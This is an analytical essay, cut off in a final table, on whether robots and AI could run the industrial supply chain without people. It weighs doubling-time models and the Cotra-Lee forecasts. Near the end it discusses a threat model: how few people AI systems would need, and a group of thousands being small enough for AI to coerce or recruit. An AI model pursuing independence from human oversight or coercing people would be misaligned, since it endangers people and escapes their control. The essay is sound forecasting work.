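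A fairly simple way to separate the two explanations for any one task is to have a skilled person try it by steering the robot remotely, using only its cameras and sensors. If the person succeeds, the robot's body is good enough and the problem is the software. If practised operators keep failing, better software probably won't be enough either, though it might react faster than they can. A film of a remotely operated robot is therefore decent evidence of what its hands can do, but no evidence of autonomy.

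Others argue that robots don't need human-like hands. Denain and Rivière point out that the company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers, and that warehouse work and light manufacturing don't require full dexterity. Timothy B. Lee, who is otherwise sceptical about humanoids, accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines, for instance by giving them bigger knobs. The screw-tightening system in Liuzhou takes this approach, so no robot hand has to handle 50 sizes of screw.

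Experience so far supports these replies for carefully arranged factory work. In 2025 Figure 02, a humanoid robot from the American company Figure AI, spent ten months at a BMW plant in South Carolina positioning metal parts for welding. It contributed to more than 30,000 cars, according to Mixnews. But it did only one operation, with parts that arrived predictably. Robots' hand skills in general still lag well behind. IRON has 21 joints in each hand and more than 1,500 touch points on its body, yet XPeng's chairman admits that its hand skills are at an early stage.

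Brooks's objection is stronger for repair. Factory designers can present every part at the same angle and keep each connector in view of a camera. A repairer has to deal with varied problems, such as a seized bolt or a plug behind cables that can only be found by touch. Redesign can help here too. UBTECH says its Walker S2 can change its own battery in about three minutes, because the company designed both the battery and the station for that purpose. But the transformers and mining trucks now in service were not designed for robot hands, and many will be in use for decades, so redesign will help only slowly.

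### The lifetime test

A population of robots has to replace its losses before it can grow. Suppose that making one robot takes *w* robot-years of work, from digging the ore to testing the finished machine, including a share of the work of making the tools. A robot that lasts *L* years can do *L* robot-years of work, which is enough to make *L*/*w* new robots. The population can therefore grow only if *L* is greater than *w*.

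Final assembly is a poor guide to *w* because it leaves out the people who make the robot's chips, steel and copper. If 1X's 200 employees reached the planned 10,000 robots a year, they would spend about 40 hours on each. The robot's price gives a rough upper limit on labor along the whole chain. NEO costs $20,000, and if that covers 1X's costs (it may not), total wages along the chain can't exceed that amount. At an assumed average wage of $20 an hour, that is at most 1,000 hours of human work. A robot that worked 4,000 hours a year at half a person's speed would do the equivalent of 2,000 human hours a year, so *w* would be at most 0.5.

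| | Durable robot | Robot that fails after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, *L* (years) | 5 | 0.058 |
| Work to make one, *w* (robot-years) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| New robots per robot, *L*/*w* | 10 | 0.12 |
| Successors that 1,000 robots can make | 10,000 | 115 |

The durable robot passes easily because it needs to spend only a tenth of its life making its replacement, which leaves the rest for running power plants or making more robots. The population of short-lived robots nearly dies out within one generation. To keep its numbers steady, each robot would have to take about a ninth as much work to make.

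In practice a robot that stops after three weeks is rarely worthless. Lee's example is a robot that goes back to the factory after a week because one motor in the elbow has worn out. Suppose that the elbow fails every three weeks but the rest of the robot lasts five years. If repairs, including the work of making spare parts, take up a share *r* of the robots' working time, the condition becomes

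*L* × (1 − *r*) > *w*

Our robot works about 230 hours in three weeks. If replacing the elbow motor takes 23 hours of robot work, *r* is 0.1, and each robot can still make nine others in its lifetime. If every failure means shipping the robot to a distant factory and rebuilding the arm, which takes 230 hours, *r* is 1 and the robots do nothing but repair each other. The elbow is equally unreliable in both cases, so easy repair can make up for a lot of unreliability, and a factory needs to automate repair as well as assembly.

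Lee considers reliability and repair cost one of the two big obstacles for humanoids, along with hands. Somebody has to replace a worn gear, whereas a cut finger heals by itself. He also points out that an AI population that needed only a thousand bodies could cope with weekly breakdowns by constantly repairing or replacing the bodies. That would work only if somebody else made the replacements, because the inequality is the same for a thousand robots as for a billion.

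Useful data on *L* are scarce. 1X says that its reliability lab has run more than 20 million test cycles. But a joint that moves once a second for 4,000 hours a year goes through 14.4 million cycles a year, so a single joint would reach 20 million in less than 17 months. The ten months at BMW are closer to what an assessor needs, but an assessor can't calculate a lifetime from them unless BMW or Figure also says how many robots worked there and which parts technicians replaced.

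The examples assume, generously, that robots can do every job in the chain. The humanoids in the 2026 factories can't yet do the assembly, let alone make reducers or chips, so *w* has no finite value for them and they fail the test however long they last.

### What to ask a robot factory

The answers to three questions would be more useful to a visitor to one of these factories than watching the robots, which will probably move smoothly between the shelves.

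1. Who handles the exceptions? The factory should be able to show how often a person had to step in during each shift, including people who steer robots from another building. High success rates can hide a lot of human work. At one robot every ten minutes and 2,000 screws per robot, a tightening system that got 99.9 per cent of screws right would still produce a fault every five minutes.
2. Who makes the parts? The list should name the supplier of every reducer, sensor, battery cell and chip, and then say who makes the suppliers' machines. If a company says that it makes a part itself, it's worth asking whether robots or employees do the work.
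3. Who repairs the robots? The best figure would be technician hours per 1,000 hours of robot work, together with the spare parts used and the age of the oldest robot still on the job. Without the last of these, a company can make its robots look reliable by scrapping the ones that break. The factory should also say who repairs its fixed arms and screw-tightening machines, because a humanoid that can change its own battery may still be unable to fix the line that built it.

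## Estimating how fast an automated industry could double

The lifetime test shows whether a population of robots can grow at all. How fast it grows depends on more than the robots, because each new one needs a factory to work in, electricity, and metal from a mine. Estimates of that speed usually assume that AI systems and robots can already do every job involved in making physical goods, so they don't cover when such an industry might exist.

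### Payback time and doubling time

The simplest method asks how long factories take to produce goods worth as much as the factories themselves. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, applies it to American manufacturing, which produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. The payback time is therefore 2.1 years. (The note prints billions, but that can't be right. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which Damon Binder published in 2026, puts all private plant and equipment in the US at about $27 trillion. The note's summary table also prints its formulas upside down, though the calculations are correct.)

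Payback time equals doubling time only if the owners save up their output until they can open a complete second set of factories. If each new machine starts work as soon as it is finished, it helps to make the next ones, and the stock grows like money at compound interest. With a payback time of P years and no wear, capital grows at a rate of 1/P, so

doubling time = P × ln 2 ≈ 0.69 × P

or 1.4 years in this case. Machines also wear out. If a share *d* of the capital needs replacing each year, the growth rate falls to 1/P − *d*. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20 per cent of its value a year and buildings 2 to 4 per cent, so the table assumes 8 per cent for the mixture. Each row adds to the one above.

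| Assumption | Growth rate a year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Owners reinvest everything and nothing wears out | 48% | 1.4 |
| 8 per cent of capital wears out each year | 40% | 1.7 |
| Half of the value pays for labour | 16% | 4.3 |
| Longer hours double each plant's output | 40% | 1.7 |

The last two rows cancel out, and Forethought similarly expects round-the-clock work to outweigh the cost of labour. It then allows for AI systems running the factories much better than people do, which might cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. This lowers its estimate from about two years to "roughly 1 year or less". For anyone who doubts that gain, an estimate nearer two years is more reasonable.

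### A robot that earns back its price

The note's second method starts with a single humanoid robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours and, under expert AI direction, might be twice as productive as an average worker, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

Forethought gives two reasons why robots would take longer than that to double. First, the $100,000 includes only a share of the cost of the factory, because the maker spreads the cost of the building and machinery over many years. An industry that doubles every year has to pay for a whole new factory every year. Second, building factories faster costs more. They now take a year or two to build, and a five-month doubling time would require new ones within weeks.

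An invented split of the price shows how much the first reason matters. Suppose $20,000 of the $100,000 pays for the factory, at a rate that would recover its cost in ten years. If robots have to double in D years, the industry has D years instead of ten to cover that cost, so the $20,000 becomes $20,000 × 10/D. The robot's earnings must then satisfy

240,000 × D = 80,000 + 200,000/D

which gives D = 1.1 years. At a doubling time of five months, the factory alone would cost $480,000 per robot, nearly five times what the robot would have earned.

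The note's own adjustment gives one to two years. Forethought then brings the estimate back to about a year, because AI systems would also replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's price. Forethought trusts this method less than the first. It puts the initial doubling time "on the order of a year" in one place and "on the order of a few years" in another, so it's a mistake to quote the note as a calculation of 12 months.

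### What every industry buys from every other

Both methods treat capital as a single lump, counting a dollar of breakfast cereal the same as a dollar of machine tools, although only the machine tools can help build a factory. The first also leaves out the mines and power stations that manufacturers depend on. Binder, who has a doctorate in physics and works for the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, avoids these problems in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) by using the US government's input-output tables. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to predict how much steel the US would need in 1950, with an error of a couple of percentage points.

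The calculation needs three tables. One lists the goods that each sector uses up per dollar of output, such as the steel in a car. Another lists the machines and buildings that the sector must have in place per dollar of yearly output. The third shows how much of that capital it has to replace each year. If *x* stands for the outputs of all the sectors, and the whole economy grows at rate *g* with nothing left over for consumers, then

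*x* = A*x* + D*x* + *g*B*x*

where A is the table of goods used up, D the table of wear, and B the table of capital. In words, everything the economy makes either goes into other products, replaces worn-out capital or becomes new capital. The von Neumann growth rate is the highest *g* at which the economy can stay in this balance. (It is the work of the same John von Neumann who designed the self-copying machine.) Each economy reaches that rate with one particular mix of industries. With any other mix, some sectors run short while others have capacity to spare.

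### A two-sector industry solved by hand

*The AI Industrial Explosion* uses 398 sectors, but two are enough to show how the method works. In this invented two-sector industry, machines are the only capital and electricity is the only thing they use up.

| | To make one machine a year | To supply one unit of electricity a year |
|---|---|---|
| Machines in place | 1 | 0.5 |
| Electricity used (units a year) | 2 | 0 |

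Suppose the industry makes 100 machines a year, and a tenth of all machines wear out each year. It needs 100 machines in its factories and 200 units of electricity, and supplying the electricity takes another 100 machines in power plants. So 200 machines produce 100 new ones a year. Twenty of these replace worn-out machines, and the other 80 increase the stock by 40 per cent, which gives a doubling time of 0.69/0.4, or 1.7 years.

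The factory's 100 machines make 100 more every year. After wear, that would mean 90 per cent growth and a doubling time of nine months if the factory could keep it up, but it would soon run out of electricity. Claims about how quickly one factory could copy itself usually make the mistake of considering only the factory.

In the same example, a change of energy source could slow growth even if the factory stayed the same. If the power plants needed twice as many machines to produce the same electricity, it would take 300 machines to make 100 a year. Thirty of those would replace worn-out machines, leaving 70 for expansion. Growth would fall to 23 per cent a year, and the doubling time would rise to three years.

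### Results for the American economy

For the real tables, the doubling time depends on how intensively the factories run and how much it costs to replace people. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives these doubling times, in years.

| How hard plants work | Labour is free | Robots and computing at expected cost | Ten times that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Full use of existing shifts | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.7 |
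| Round the clock, with normal maintenance | 0.82 | 0.88 | 1.5 |
| Every hour of the week, with no stops | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.0 |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the last two rows. The final row is a theoretical limit because furnaces have to cool and cutting tools wear out.

The cost of robots has little effect on how fast an automated industry could double. At the expected price of $30,000, a robot that replaces about four full-time workers pays for itself in six weeks. In the fastest-growing economy, making robots takes up only 1.4 per cent of output and data centres 0.5 per cent. Construction takes up 19.5 per cent and machinery 17.1 per cent, compared with 4.7 and 1.1 per cent of American output today.

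Two of the cost assumptions may not hold, though. The computing cost relies on an estimate of how much processing would match a human brain, and plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000. The tenfold case probably doesn't cover the expensive end of that range. The six-week payback also requires a robot that lasts well beyond six weeks, and the unreliable robot in the lifetime test failed after three weeks.

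### Delays, fuel and consumption

New capital takes time to build and install. A factory that takes two years to build ties up steel and machinery while the rest of the industry is doubling. In the two-sector industry, if every machine took six months to reach its place, the machines arriving today would have been made when the industry was smaller, and growth would fall from 40 to about 32 per cent. With a two-year delay, it would fall to 22 per cent.

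In the American figures, too, a two-year wait for buildings reduces the growth rate, from 0.79 to 0.49, if plants run round the clock and equipment arrives immediately. The average wait is only about half the construction time, because builders install the last materials just before the factory opens. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, so the average wait was under three months, but most factories take one to two years to build.

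*The AI Industrial Explosion* adds the main complications one at a time, for plants running round the clock.

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Mines and wells needing twice the capital | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Waits of six months for buildings, one for equipment | 0.59 | 1.2 |
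| Some output going to consumers | 0.32 | 2.2 |

Consumption affects the doubling time most. Binder puts the doubling time at 20 months if the economy reinvests half of its output, which seems to be twice the roughly ten months in the case without construction delays. With the delays and extra mining costs, halving the growth rate gives about 28 months. The result also depends on whether output is halved before or after subtracting replacements. The two-sector industry makes 100 machines a year and needs 20 for replacement. If consumers take half of the other 80, 40 are left to add to the stock, and growth is 20 per cent. If they take half of all 100, 30 are left after replacement, and growth is 15 per cent.

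An economy that stopped burning fossil fuels would grow more slowly, because solar panels and batteries need more capital to supply the same energy. The growth rate falls from 0.79 a year to 0.45 (doubling in about 1.5 years) with solar power and four hours of batteries at the costs expected for 2030, or to 0.50 (about 1.4 years) with nuclear power. Reinvesting only half of net output would lengthen the solar doubling time to about three years, before any construction delays. Four hours of storage also won't run a factory through the night, so the solar estimates are somewhat too fast.

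### Why the first doubling takes longer

The von Neumann growth rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. In the two-sector example, the right mix is half the machines in factories and half in power plants. If 150 of the 200 machines start in power plants, the 50 in factories can make only 50 machines a year. After allowing for wear, the stock grows by 15 per cent instead of 40 per cent. Growth speeds up only as new machines go into the factories.

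A sector that starts near zero also takes years to matter, however fast it grows. If robot-run industry begins at 1 per cent of the size of today's economy and doubles every year, it reaches 8 per cent after three years. It then passes 100 per cent before the end of the seventh. Money from outside can shorten the wait. Suppose the rest of the economy invests a share *s* of its yearly output in the new sector, which grows at rate *g* and reinvests everything. If matching today's output takes capital worth *k* years of that output, the new sector gets there after

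T = (1/*g*) × ln(1 + *gk*/*s*)

years. The table uses a growth rate of 0.6 and capital worth three years of output.

| Share of today's output invested | Years until the new sector matches today's economy |
|---|---|
| 13% | 4.5 |
| 1% | 8.7 |
| 0.1% | 12.5 |

The investment in the first row is close to what the US now spends on buildings, equipment and housing together. Dividing the investment by 130 makes the wait less than three times as long, so reluctant investors could delay an industrial explosion by several years but would have trouble preventing it.

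Binder also modelled the change sector by sector, using a version of the tables with 71 industries. An imaginary planner decides which industries to expand, and in the main version of the model, people's consumption never falls below today's level. Machinery and metal production double within months, because they are small today and the planner can divert goods to them from elsewhere. Electricity output takes about four years to double, then two more to double again, because the industry is already large and power plants need a lot of capital. Without construction delays, and with plants running round the clock, the first doubling of electricity output would take 2.4 years.

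Four years is quick for a real economy, which has no such planner. Owners would compete for the same machine tools, and some would build the wrong things. But the model starts from today's economy, while companies would probably have built many robots and factories before AI could do every job. The number of robots in the model grows from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years, which would require production near the top of the range that Denain and Rivière think plausible for 2030.

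The early years might not look like explosive industrial growth to people living through them. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and builders, and thinks factories might hire more people for a while. Electricity output is a better measure of progress than the number of robots, because the number of robots can grow tenfold from a tiny base without much effect on anything else.

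### Could growth speed up?

Forethought expects the growth rate to rise over three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, for example by watching through a phone camera and giving advice. Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold: twofold from more productive workers, threefold from better-run firms, and twofold from office staff moving to manual jobs. In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. The third is nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines build things from the bottom up.

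The tenfold figure is hard to believe as it stands. Workers who make ten times as many cars need ten times as much steel, so the mines, mills and power plants would have to grow too. The best firms also owe part of their lead to pricing and location, which better management can't reproduce. But the first stage still matters to an assessor as a warning that AI systems could cause a jump in output while depending completely on human manual labor.

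In the second stage, practice would make robots cheaper to produce. Researchers measure this with learning curves, which show how many times production has to double before costs halve. Forethought collected figures of 1 to 2.5 doublings for hardware industries, 2 to 10 for energy, and about 3 for the whole economy. Its figure of 1 for robots comes from the investment company ARK Invest, which didn't publish the data. The note assumes that the growth rate doubles whenever robots become twice as easy to make, and estimates that this would take one to five doublings of the robot population.

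Suppose the first doubling takes a year, and that after every three doublings costs halve, which also halves the time each doubling takes. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, the next three take nine months, and so on. However long the series continues, the total never reaches six years. No industry can double infinitely many times in six years, so the pattern must break down at some point, but the arithmetic can't show when.

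Cheaper robots alone would speed up growth very little. In Binder's figures for plants that work as they do now, making labour free raises the growth rate only from 0.56 to 0.61. The growth rate would double only if machinery, steelworks and buildings also became twice as easy to make. There is less reason to expect that for concrete than for robots. Forethought says that other kinds of capital with slower learning curves could hold growth back.

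Binder sees more room for improvement in changing how factories work, since today's methods suit an economy with expensive labour. Older steel mills used more workers and less machinery per tonne, which is uneconomic at American wages but would make sense if robots were cheap and a shortage of machinery limited growth. So would cheap equipment that wears out quickly, because a machine's first year matters far more than its twentieth if the economy doubles every year. With changes like these, he estimates a doubling time of four to eight months, although his figures for some of them rest on rough guesses.

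### Speculative limits

Estimates of the fastest possible growth are much less certain. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power* calculates how fast a very light solar power system could double if energy were the only limit. The system uses thin plastic panels that last a year and batteries made mostly from iron ore. After allowing for factories, construction and up to 12 days of transport at each step, the shortest doubling time is between about ten days and a month. Nobody has built such a system, and the panels need materials that no company yet produces on that scale. Binder also thinks that chips, robots and vehicles, which the calculation leaves out, might take longer to reproduce.

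Forethought looks at animals instead. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Forethought takes days or weeks as a rough limit for machines complex enough to rebuild an economy. The comparison is weak because flies and rats eat food that other organisms have already made, which means they have low closure, in the terms used for factories. Some algae don't need such food and can double in a few hours from light, water, air and dissolved minerals, but they can't make power lines or motors.

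The note also extends its learning curves until robots use 5 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, which would be enough for about 100 trillion of them. The cautious version gives a final doubling time of a few days, and the middle one a few hours. The most aggressive version gives less than a second, an implausible result that is a good reason not to rely on the other two, since they use the same method.

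### Permits, adoption and demand

Binder accepts that regulation would slow deployment, but expects some state or country to allow robot factories because the profits would be so large. The effect of permits depends on how often an owner has to wait for one. A single two-year ban on robot factories delays growth by two years but doesn't change its rate. A two-year wait for each new plant recurs with every doubling, and in the two-sector industry it cuts the growth rate nearly in half, just as a construction delay does.

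Slow adoption would mostly delay the start of growth rather than reduce its rate, because new robot-run mines don't have to wait for old ones to retire their trucks. Binder argues that a delay of a few years hardly matters when nobody knows whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Those years could still matter a great deal to a government trying to prepare.

Demand seems unlikely to limit the first few doublings. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is over three doublings. Many of those people might have no wages to spend, but the owners of the machines could then buy more machines. Demand would affect the growth rate mainly through the share of output that owners reinvest.

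### Minerals

Nearly all the copper that people have ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use. Doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines would take roughly the same amount again, or 35 years of mining at today's rate. Doubling it in one year would require mining 35 times as fast. The ore also gets poorer as miners use up the best deposits. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that each tonne of copper would need 1.4 times as much mining equipment in an economy twice today's size, and 3.3 times as much in an economy ten times today's size.

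Poor ore slows growth only slightly, because mining is such a small part of the economy. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed five times as much capital, the growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.78. Aluminium can replace copper in most cables and motors, though the motors would be about 30 per cent larger. The time it takes to open a mine is probably a bigger problem than poor ore, especially in the first few years, before investors have had time to start enough mines.

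Some materials would limit how far growth could go. The remaining oil could support an economy only about two to four times today's size, so growth beyond that would need other energy sources. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run short after a few doublings of world power supply if everyone built the light solar panels described above. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues that the world lacks enough of the resources now in use to produce 30 times today's GDP. Binder's figures support this for oil. But thirtyfold growth is almost five doublings, so the economy could still grow a lot, and rapidly, before reaching that limit, and substitutes could raise the limit.

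### Dollars in place of tonnes

The tables record dollar values, not the tonnes of material and kilowatt-hours of energy a robot industry would need. Similarly, the economist Phil Trammell says in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI* that real GDP "is not a quantity". Statisticians use prices to combine many different goods into one figure, and those prices would change enormously if machines made everything.

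Prices distort the von Neumann growth rate less than this suggests. In the two-sector industry, pricing electricity at $1 or $100 a unit changes the entries in the table but not the growth rate, because 200 machines still make 100 more. Problems arise when one sector contains many different goods. A table that combines all chip-making equipment doesn't show how much depends on ASML's lithography machines, or how quickly ASML could make more. Profits can distort the figures too. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gets a doubling time of only 0.6 years for Ireland, because multinational companies report output there that they produce elsewhere.

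The objection applies much more strongly to the example of the robot that earns $240,000 a year. Its work is worth that much only while human wages set the price. Once there are millions of such robots, the price of their work will fall, even though each one does as much work as before.

### Tasks that only people can do

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call the tasks that machines can't take over "weak links". If production needs every task, the slowest one limits total output, and making machines better at the others helps less and less. Jones and Tonetti therefore expect AI to speed up economic growth only gradually.

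Binder replies that people who lose their other work can move to the tasks that remain. If people still have to do one task in 20, and each task now takes the same amount of work, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. More generally, the maximum growth factor is one divided by the share of tasks that people still have to do.

| Share of work only people can do | Possible growth in output | Number of doublings |
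|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2-fold | 1 |
| 1 in 5 | 5-fold | 2.3 |
| 1 in 20 | 20-fold | 4.3 |
| 1 in 100 | 100-fold | 6.6 |

The reply works well for tasks that most people can learn quickly, like clearing a blocked conveyor, but poorly for tasks that need expertise. If only one worker in 1,000 can fix a certain fault in a chip plant, and training takes ten years, freeing the other 999 won't help for a decade. Scattered sites also raise the number of people needed, as they do in mining. Binder expects someone to automate the last tasks before a 20-fold expansion is complete, but that is a further prediction about technology that his tables can't support.

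The two sides are partly talking about different things. Jones and Tonetti consider the whole economy, including services such as medicine and teaching, whereas Binder measures only physical production. GDP could grow slowly while the output of steel and machinery doubled every year or two. Physical output is the relevant measure for AI systems that need chips and electricity, so a weak link in chip-making would hold them back but a shortage of human babysitters wouldn't.

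If some indispensable task in mining, energy or chip-making can never be automated, full automation won't happen and the doubling times in Binder's tables will never apply. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, made a similar point, commenting that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. *The AI Industrial Explosion* comes close to conceding this. It treats a forecast of slow growth as, in effect, a forecast that full automation won't happen, and accepts that such a forecast may be right.

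## Forecasting when people would no longer be needed

Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about whether full automation will happen soon, or at all. Cotra wrote in January 2026 that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. Lee replied that 20 years is the earliest that sounds plausible to him (Cotra and Lee). He gives it less than a 10 per cent chance of happening by then and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of never happening. His median estimate is 50 years, or about 2076.

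### Where the forty years come from

Lee's figures help explain the gap between ten years and fifty. After someone builds a humanoid that can do everything a human worker can, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots. If the prototype existed today, that would put self-sufficient AI between 2036 and 2046. So the other 30 to 40 years must be mostly a wait for the prototype. Lee seems to expect the body to take longer to develop than the mind, since he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental skills within ten years.

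If Cotra is right that minds hold robots back more than bodies do, better software could run on many existing robots, since factories already make tens of thousands of humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière calculate that if the recent growth trend continued, it would lead to about 75 million humanoids in 2031, though they call that figure much more speculative than their others. Lee accepts that output and cost become fairly predictable once a good robot is in production, but not that today's humanoids are good enough to count as the start of such a trend.

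Lee's main evidence is how slowly other robots have spread. Six years before the discussion, he went to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunch around a university campus at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He can't say exactly why, though he suspects thin profit margins and the work of making the robots reliable and maintaining them.

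His other example is Waymo, the driverless taxi company. Ten years ago its software handled 99 per cent of cases correctly, but it proved very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99 per cent, or a hundredth as many mistakes. Waymo's cars now work, but Lee expects the company to need years to build enough of them and get permission to run them.

These examples are better evidence for a delay of ten or twenty years than for one of fifty, because they concern making a robot reliable and selling it widely, whereas most of Lee's fifty years are spent inventing a good enough body. The choice of example also matters. Driverless mine trucks have recently spread fast in China but slowly elsewhere, so the speed evidently depends on who pays for the machine and who has to approve it.

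Cotra's date depends on a chain of events. In Planned Obsolescence, she expects AI systems to be able to do AI research without people, however badly, within a couple of years. After another couple of years, they would matter more to that research than people do, and within a year of that, people would only slow it down. The whole sequence would take about five years. The resulting AI systems would probably need far less data to learn new skills, such as mining, chip-making and operating robots. The main remaining work would be installing AI in enough places and building enough actuators for it to control.

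Cotra expects companies to automate physical work and research in parallel. If they started on the physical work only after automating the research, they would have about five years for it, which is very short for mines and power plants. Working on both at once makes her schedule more plausible. It also means people can test the schedule now, because the number of workers that mines, chip plants and power stations need should already be falling.

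The two also disagree about whether more intelligent AI could make people unnecessary without using humanoid robots. Cotra imagines AI systems in a data centre directing people and robots in biology laboratories until they produce tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She thinks it's hard to be confident that the chance of this is very low. Lee suspects it would take even very clever AI decades. He compares humanoids to artificial birds, saying that aircraft outdo birds in some ways but nobody is close to building a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch.

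A forecaster should estimate this route separately, because robot counts don't measure it and even a small chance can change the total. For example, if humanoids have a 40 per cent chance of making AI self-sufficient within ten years and other routes have an independent 15 per cent chance, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (0.60 × 0.85), or 49 per cent.

### Counting people instead of naming a year

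A forecast of a single date takes a long time to test, and the result may be only weak evidence. Cotra gave a chance of just under 50 per cent that AI systems would still need people in 2036, and Lee gave at least 90 per cent. If, after ten years of waiting, AI systems do still need people, someone who initially thought the two equally likely to be right should favour Lee by only about two to one.

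Forecasters can look for change every year in the number of people the AI production stack needs to keep running. Cotra calls self-sufficiency "a pretty late milestone" and expects weaker milestones to be more useful for policy. She wants to know how many people could die today without affecting the AI systems, and how that number changes. Whether AI needs a million people, 100,000 or 1,000 matters to her because a group of a few thousand is small enough for AI systems to coerce or recruit.

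Cotra and Lee both put the number of people needed today in the tens of millions, but they disagree about how low it could go before it reaches zero. Cotra asked Lee about an AI population that survives with the help of a thousand unskilled people, who wear cameras and earpieces and follow the AI systems' instructions. Lee thinks something like this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, although he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. But he thinks it would take tens of millions of people, and he doubts Cotra's figure of thousands even if millions of robots do most of the work.

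We can test Cotra's figure of "thousands" with the staffing arithmetic for mines. Filling one post around the clock takes 4.4 people, so 5,000 people can fill about 1,100 posts. If each site needs five different specialists, that is enough for only about 230 sites worldwide. Cotra's figure is therefore plausible only if the stack has shrunk to a few hundred sites that need people, or if robots have taken over every post at most sites.

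An estimate of how many people are still needed should also record how long it would take to train substitutes for them. Ten thousand chip engineers would be much harder to replace than ten thousand people who only follow instructions, whose work almost anyone could do.

### Working out one sector

To estimate the remaining workforce, an assessor takes each sector of the stack in turn, from mining to transport, and calculates

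remaining workforce = workers × share of output that serves AI × share of the work that machines can't yet do

The only work to subtract in the last term is work that people still do but machines could do unaided. Employment figures already exclude work that machines have taken over, so subtracting the work done by a mine's driverless trucks from its current staff would count it twice.

The low estimate below for the American power sector starts from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' count of workers at private power generation companies. The high estimate starts from the broader federal survey's employment totals for generation and the grid. The percentages are assumptions.

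| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 161,100 | 2,419,000 |
| Share of electricity that serves AI | 2% | 8% |
| Share of the work that machines can't yet do | 50% | 100% |
| Remaining workforce | 1,600 | 194,000 |

The high estimate is 120 times the low one. The choice of which workers to count accounts for a factor of 15, the share of electricity for four, and the abilities of machines for only two. Better data on who works where would therefore narrow the range more than better data on robots.

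Both estimates also count fractions of workers. If AI uses 2 per cent of a power station's output, the formula counts 2 per cent of its staff, but the station would stop without most of the others too. Counting everyone in the sector gives 2.4 million people. But in an emergency, AI systems could cut off all other customers and keep only a few stations running. Twenty stations with 20 posts each would need 20 × 20 × 4.4, or about 1,800 people, plus the people who make spare parts. So the number of people needed for one sector in one country could be in the thousands or the millions, even if everyone agrees about what robots can do. Cotra and Lee may disagree partly because she is thinking of a stripped-down stack and he is thinking of a modern civilisation with all its products.

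The same method gives a rough check on their guess for today. The International Energy Agency's figures imply that about 21 million people work in the power sector worldwide. Even if 8 per cent of the world's electricity served AI, AI's share of those workers would be only about 1.7 million. A total in the tens of millions would have to come mostly from other sectors, or include many workers who also serve other users.

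Making more robots would at first increase the number of people needed. Denain and Rivière estimate that producing 10 million humanoids a year would take factory space equal to about 20 of Tesla's Texas plants, and that building this space would take roughly 40,000 people. Adding the 40,000 to 120,000 people who would run the factories gives a total of 80,000 to 160,000, not counting anyone who makes the parts.

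### What developers say they want

Cotra's forecast assumes that companies will try to automate the whole stack. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, stated that ambition clearly in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He imagines people making the first million humanoid robots "the old-fashioned way". Those robots would then run the entire supply chain, from digging and refining minerals to driving trucks and operating factories, and use it to build more robots, chip plants and data centres. He writes that robots that can build other robots "aren't that far off".

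The passage is conditional and gives no date, so it's better evidence of what Altman hopes for than of what OpenAI plans. His only dated claim about robots is that 2027 "may see the arrival of robots that can do tasks in the real world". This prediction is too vague to test, because a humanoid was already positioning parts at a BMW plant in 2025.

The date of the first million humanoid robots is easier to forecast. If companies ship about 55,000 in 2026, which would match their pace so far, and output then doubles every nine months, the total will pass a million in 2029, or in early 2030 if output doubles only once a year. Reaching a million would not show that those robots could run a mine.

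Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, has gone further and promised that a billion humanoid robots would outproduce all of humanity within a decade, according to Phillips (2026) in *Musk Said Robots Will Outproduce All Humans, Then Promised Austin 30,000 Jobs*. To get there from 55,000 robots a year, production would have to double about every nine months for ten years. Musk also pledged tens of thousands of human jobs in Austin to build the robots. The two promises are compatible because people have to build the first robots, though Phillips sees a contradiction. The jobs pledge suggests that Tesla expects to need more people for some time.

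### Musk's targets and what came of them

Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, has the longest public record of targets. The first two targets in the table come from *Tesla to have humanoid robots for internal use next year, Musk says* (Reuters, 2024) and *Tesla's humanoid robots are going to arrive a bit later* (Morris, 2024). The other two come from Electrek (2026).

| Date | Musk's target | Result |
|---|---|---|
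| April 2024 | Robots doing factory tasks by the end of 2024 | In July 2024 he moved this to 2025 |
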